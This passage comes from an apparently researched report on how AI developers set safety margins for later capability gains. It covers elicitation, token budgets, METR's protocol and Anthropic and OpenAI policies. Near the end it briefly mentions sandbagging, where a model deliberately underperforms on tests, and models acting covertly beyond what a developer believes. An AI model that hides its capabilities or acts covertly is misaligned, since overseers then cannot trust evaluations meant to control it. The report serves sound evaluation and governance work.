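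In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests why the useful budget has grown. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 probably stopped improving at about the largest number of tokens they had used per task in training. Some newer models keep improving well past that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Tillman sets the training limit, N, at the level below which 99 per cent of the training compute was spent, so that a few unusually long training tasks don't distort the comparison.

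Tillman measures how well the improvement continues with a slope p. If f is the curve that fits the model's performance up to N, then performance at a larger budget B is

f(N) + p × (f(B) − f(N))

Suppose a model scores 50 per cent at its training limit of 100,000 tokens, and the curve predicts 70 per cent at a million. If it reaches 60 per cent, it has made half the predicted gain, so p is 0.5. A model that gains nothing past its training limit has a slope of zero.

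Tillman thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know how much compute developers used per task in training. If Tillman is right, the argument for the shrinking view may have been accurate for the models of October 2025, since it covered only budgets like those used in training. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released around then, gained little beyond 5 million tokens, which is consistent with this.

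The two sides disagree less about the size of the gap that large budgets reveal than about its importance. In the October debate, the debater who argued that the gap is shrinking guessed that vast spending might give a model the abilities of models 6 to 12 months in the future, but at a cost that made it somewhat impractical. AISI later found that twenty times the tokens raised the time horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. At AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, that is about 13 months of progress. The two figures have different baselines, because AISI started from a deliberately low token cap and the debater started from GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

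Cost no longer looks like a serious obstacle for tasks of this kind, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Much longer tasks can still be expensive. AISI cites a test called MirrorCode, in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford such runs with models that are already public.

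On this evidence, the equal-budget gap has probably narrowed for coding and mathematics, while the large-budget gap has probably widened since late 2025. Nobody has good enough measurements to tell whether either gap has changed for work that is hard to check.

### Retesting old models

A participant in the October debate suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with maximum elicitation. Regular retests could answer this. A laboratory would keep a private set of tasks and several models with fixed weights, and retest each model every six months with the best methods then available. Each retest would use both the original token budget and a much larger one, to track the two gaps separately.

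The results would need to compare models the same length of time after release, because people have had longer to learn how to use the older ones. If, at equal budgets and from similar starting scores, new methods added 15 points to a 2024 model in its first year and 5 to a 2026 model in its first year, the equal-budget gap would have shrunk. The tasks would also have to be hard enough to leave the newer model room to improve.

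No published series appears to meet these conditions. METR's record of time horizons comes closest. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, using a larger set of tasks and new testing software. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. This is evidence that the first tests did not greatly underestimate those models, but it is weak because the tasks changed along with the software and METR was not trying to find the best set-up for each old model.

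METR's reasons for leaving out the other 19 models show why such a series is difficult. Some were no longer publicly available, a problem that open-weight models would avoid. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR also skips some new releases because its capacity is limited.

Full evaluations also require a lot of compute. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes one as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of almost 27 billion tokens per model. The researchers could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs cut off at a million tokens each. But newer models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict, so short runs could be enough to rank the models in a series without revealing the abilities that appear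 only with a large token budget.

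## What the cases imply for safety margins

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards before release if it can solve 40 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, and the model solves 30 per cent in the first test. The developer then uses past cases to estimate how much other people might later add to that score. METR's best scaffold added 8 points to GPT-4's score. The same gain would bring this model to 38 per cent, so it would not need the extra safeguards. AISI suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That gain of 25 points would bring this model to 55 per cent, so it would need them.

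Both figures are less certain than they look. METR's result was compatible with a gain of between zero and about 16 points. AISI's figure illustrates what a larger budget could do and isn't a measurement of a particular model. It also starts from 5 per cent, and a rise from 5 to 30 per cent multiplies the odds of success by about eight. The same change in odds would take a model from 30 to 78 per cent. METR's gain doesn't need this conversion because its model started at 30 per cent, like the one in the example.

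| Past case used as the guide | Assumed gain | Projected score (per cent) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's scaffold, best estimate | 8 points | 38 | Pass |
| AISI's two weeks of scaffold work | Nearly 10 points | Just under 40 | Pass |
| METR's scaffold, upper end | About 16 points | 46 | Fail |
| AISI's larger token budget, in points | 25 points | 55 | Fail |
| AISI's larger token budget, in odds | Eight times the odds | 78 | Fail |

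Which case is the best guide to the safety margin depends on what the developer's own test left out. If the test used a good scaffold but stopped at 2 million tokens, the token case applies. If it already allowed 50 million tokens, adding 25 points would count the same improvement twice. If the scaffold was poor and the token budget was small, the developer has to allow for both, and the two gains may be larger together than apart, as they were in Google's Naptime tests.

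### What past cases can calibrate

Many of the cases became known because the gain was large. A team that works on a scaffold for a month and gains one point has little to publish. Suppose ten teams each try a different method, and eight gain 2 points while two gain 20. The average gain is 5.6 points, but if only the two large gains are published, readers will expect 20.

Part of this bias is harmless when setting a safety margin. An attacker can also try ten methods and keep the best one, so 20 points is the right figure if all ten teams worked on the same dangerous task. The figure is misleading if each team worked on a different task and the two successes came from tasks that happened to suit the method, because an attacker who needs a particular task done can't switch to one on which models improve more easily.

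Most of the tasks in the published cases are also harmless ones, such as arithmetic, software repairs and puzzle games. It isn't clear which way this biases the estimate. METR thought dangerous tasks might leave more room for easy gains, but fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking.

Gains also vary too much between fields for the gain in one to predict the gain in another. A larger token budget, for example, helped far more on expert mathematics than on medical conversations. The size of a gain also depends as much on the first test as on the model, since the biggest gains followed the weakest first tests, such as Meta's hacking tests, which gave the model no tools.

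The cases show what can go wrong in a test more clearly than they show how many points to add to its score. A test that discards the model's reasoning, stops at a low token cap or counts refusals as inability could be wrong by tens of points. Repairing such a test and running it again usually takes less work than deciding how large a margin would make up for its errors.

### The SaferAI forecast

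In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They did the work for SaferAI, which wanted the figure for its risk assessments of models whose weights are published or stolen. They extended Davidson and colleagues' survey of compute-equivalent gains and ran no experiments. They counted only methods that cost at most a tenth as much as the original training and raised the running cost to at most 100 times the usual level.

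The estimate has three steps, each involving guesswork. First, Lifland and colleagues reduced each published gain to what they thought it would be on an average task. For example, training a model to use a web browser improved question answering as much as about 20 times the compute would, and they cut this to 8 times because it helps less with other work. Second, they combined the methods within each of five categories, giving less credit to a method that overlaps with earlier ones. They estimated that training a model to use several tools was equivalent to 7 times the compute on its own, but it raised the combined gain for tools only from 9 times to 16 times.

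Third, they combined the categories. With the totals sorted from largest to smallest, the formula is

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

so the largest category counts in full and each later one counts for less. By October 2023 their totals were 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among several answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. The formula turns these into a gain of about 45,000. Multiplying the five numbers together would have given about 860 million, which shows how much depends on the assumed overlap.

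The estimated trend was roughly a tenfold compute-equivalent gain per year. The 0.6 in the formula was a guess, and other values that the researchers considered defensible gave yearly gains from fourfold to fortyfold. In the table behind the estimate, the total for training data also jumps without explanation from 30 to 134 at a method that the researchers rated as adding nothing to the earlier ones. Without that jump, the formula gives about 19,000 instead of 45,000. This affects the yearly rate less, because the rate depends on the logarithm of the total.

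The forecast doesn't settle the decision in the worked example. If each doubling of training compute adds 5 points on the hacking test, a tenfold gain within a year would take the model from 30 to about 47 per cent. A fourfold gain would take it to exactly 40, and a fortyfold gain to about 57. At Anthropic's informal estimate of about threefold a year, it would reach only 38.

Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, though they expected some of the errors to cancel out. Newer methods tend to use more computation, which makes progress look faster than it would be with a fixed amount, but the list leaves out methods whose effect nobody had measured, which makes it look slower. They were more worried about diminishing returns. Their data came from many different models, so they couldn't tell from it how quickly the gains shrink on a single model, and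 they doubted that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended applying combinations of methods to one fixed model, using tests related to dangerous abilities, and reporting the scores directly instead of converting them into compute.

### Fixed margins

Davidson and colleagues recommended that safety policies include a "safety buffer", which would restrict a model if later improvements were likely to make it dangerous. The simplest version is a fixed margin, such as 10 points on a given test or a set multiple of training compute. A developer can announce the margin before knowing the score, so nobody has to decide how much improvement seems plausible as a release date approaches. Outsiders can also check whether the developer kept to it.

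A fixed margin rewards poor testing. Suppose the danger level is 40 per cent and each laboratory adds a margin of 8 points to its test score. Two laboratories test the same model, which could reach 42 per cent with good elicitation. The careful laboratory measures 38 per cent, projects 46 and holds the model back, while the careless one measures 30, projects 38 and releases it. A fixed margin makes sense only alongside a minimum standard for the test itself.

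### Margins for particular attackers

A margin can instead depend on the field and on who is likely to misuse the model. The AI Security Institute points out that attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. Someone without subject knowledge may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so a high pass@k in biology is less useful to them than to a trained biologist. In hacking, however, the same person can pay for more attempts.

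Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) already separates attackers in this way when it defines dangerous abilities. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons applies to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for new weapons applies to well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. A test for the first threshold could reasonably use public scaffolds and modest budgets, while a test for the second would have to include fine-tuning and months of expert work.

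This approach uses the evidence better than a single number does, but most of the field-specific measurements it needs don't exist. The differences between attackers also shrink with time. Once an expert publishes a scaffold, a novice can download it, so a margin based on what novices can do today will soon be too small.

### Stronger elicitation in place of a margin

The more of a model's capability testers find, the less the safety margin has to cover. This is the reasoning behind METR's elicitation guidelines, which let testers count a spurious failure as a success. Suppose the model in the worked decision failed 70 of 100 tasks, and the records show that in 12 of them the only problem was a badly formatted command. Counting those 12 as solved raises the score from 30 to 42 per cent, so the model fails the safety test without any forecast of later gains.

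The guidelines still allow a margin. Testers have to declare that they believe it is large enough, and ideally someone later compares their projection with the model's actual capabilities. A record of such comparisons would be much better evidence for the size of a margin than the published jumps in capability, because it would include cases where capability barely rose.

In an example of a full testing protocol, METR (2024) writes that if a developer's team can't greatly improve a model through a month of elicitation, that is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will without a large effort. METR doesn't rate the evidence higher because the team may have missed a simple trick, and because general progress with agents may later make easy what is now hard. Elicitation bounties would help with the first problem by bringing in more people, but testing today can't include methods that nobody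 has invented.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. METR thought it reasonable to spend a month and less than $2 million on each evaluation, or about $20 million a year for a developer that needs ten. Developers have sometimes skipped much cheaper steps. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its safety tests had not used basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities was low.

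### Retesting after release

Retesting lets a developer measure some of the improvement it would otherwise have to forecast. If it tests its models every six months, the margin has to cover only the improvement that could appear before the next test and during the time it takes to respond. The developer can also retest with methods that didn't exist at the first test.

Testing more often can leave less time to improve the tests. When Anthropic tested every three months, it found that its teams were focusing on finishing evaluations instead of improving them. It finished one round three days late because staff were still working on elicitation, and then extended the interval to six months.

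A retest helps only if someone can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. For such a model, the evidence favours first tests that try hard to bring out its full capabilities, regular retests, and a moderate safety margin to cover the time between them.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a bad result in a later test comes too late to withdraw the model. The safety margin therefore has to cover every improvement anyone might make for as long as people keep copies. It also has to cover fine-tuning, which users of a hosted model can do only if the company offers it. Under METR's protocol, a decision to publish weights has to account for how other people might train the model further.

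A model released with open weights needs a wider safety margin than a hosted model that will be retested. Suppose outsiders can add 12 points to a model's score in the first year after release, and that the gain halves each year after that. The total approaches 24 points, with about 7 coming in the first six months. If the danger level is 40 per cent, a hosted model that starts at 30 passes, because it would reach only 37 before its first retest at six months. The same model with open weights fails, because it would eventually reach about 54. If the yearly gains don't shrink, no margin is wide enough, and the developer needs another reason to think release is safe.

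One such reason might be that better open models will exist by then. But that depends on other developers' decisions, and every developer can make the same argument at the same time. A hosted model with poorly protected weights needs a margin closer to that of an open model, because nobody can withdraw a stolen copy either.

### The cost of too wide a margin

With a danger level of 40 per cent and a margin of 25 points, a developer could release only models that score 15 per cent or less. Many of the models it held back would never have become dangerous. People who would have used them, including security teams looking for flaws to repair, would lose the benefit. The developer would also spend money and staff time protecting against a risk that may not exist.

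METR wanted its protocol to avoid excessive caution. It suggests setting the first threshold low, but responding to a high score by pausing and running better tests before paying for expensive safeguards, so that a false alarm costs less. METR acknowledges that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants, so it asks for independent experts to review them.

Companies may also abandon a very wide safety margin. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But it raises the concern that other companies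 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### METR's example protocol

METR's March 2024 protocol shows most clearly where an allowance for later gains fits into a decision. Testers run the model on tasks of many lengths and combine the results into one score. They then adjust the score for gains that could come later, such as from several months of elicitation or further training, and compare the adjusted score with the danger threshold. METR offered its own GPT-4 experiment, the source of the 8-point gain, as a rough example of how to estimate the adjustment.

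The score is a time horizon, but METR calculates it more simply here than in its later work. Tasks that take a person 1 to 4 minutes are level 0, those that take 4 to 16 minutes are level 1, and each further level is four times as long. The tester adds up the success rates at all levels to get a total L, and the horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

Suppose a model solves all the tasks at level 0, 80 per cent at level 1, 50 per cent at level 2, 20 per cent at level 3 and none above. L is 2.5, which gives a horizon of 32 minutes. If better elicitation adds 8 points at each of levels 1 to 4, L rises to 2.82 and the horizon to 50 minutes. If it adds 16 points, the horizon rises to 78 minutes. Gains that look modest at each level can together more than double the horizon.

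METR did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one bound that it called very conservative. If a model's measured horizon is under an hour, then releasing it, or even training a version with four times the effective compute, is unlikely to carry more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The bound applies to the score before any adjustment, so it already includes room for later gains. The model in the example meets it, with a horizon of 32 minutes. METR has since measured horizons of many hours for leading models, although with a different method, so those models no longer fall within the bound.

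The protocol also accounts for chance variation in scores. If a developer needs to be 95 per cent confident that a model is below a threshold, and the 95 per cent interval around its score includes the threshold, the developer must either rerun the tasks until the interval no longer includes it or treat the model as above the threshold. In the worked decision, a six-point margin of error around the score of 30 would put the top of the interval at 36, below the threshold of 40. Adding METR's 8 points would raise the top to 44, so the model would not pass on the first round of tests.

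In the protocol, METR asked for a token budget worth at least twice the cost of having a person do the same task. It saw little reason to go much higher because agents generally made poor use of extra tokens. AISI found that this stopped being true of the best models in hacking tests around November 2025. A tester who follows the protocol today should therefore check whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out.

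### Company policies in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was unusually specific in calling for a sixfold scaling buffer between the tested model and the danger threshold, 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, and new tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer and the compute figure. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also disclosed that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

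The replacement called for testers to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computation, or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required a model without stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but no longer gave the distance as a multiple.

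Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The rewritten policy relies on repeated reporting instead of a numerical buffer. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models, with evidence about their abilities and an assessment of the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the same schedule in October.

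Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither case includes a better scaffold for a model already on sale. If an outside group published such a scaffold the day after a Risk Report, the policy might not require Anthropic to account for it for up to six months, which would be a long time for a change as large as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol's new memory settings.

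Anthropic acknowledges that its tests may miss abilities. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among other limitations, that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

OpenAI also relies on reassessment. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for models at the High danger level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework treats the result of any one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it combines tests that OpenAI can repeat often with rarer, more thorough ones. The framework also lists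 sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, as an area for research. A safety margin that assumes models fail tests only when they can't do better would not work for a model that did this.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a further document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach, and some of its internal practices go beyond what those laws require.
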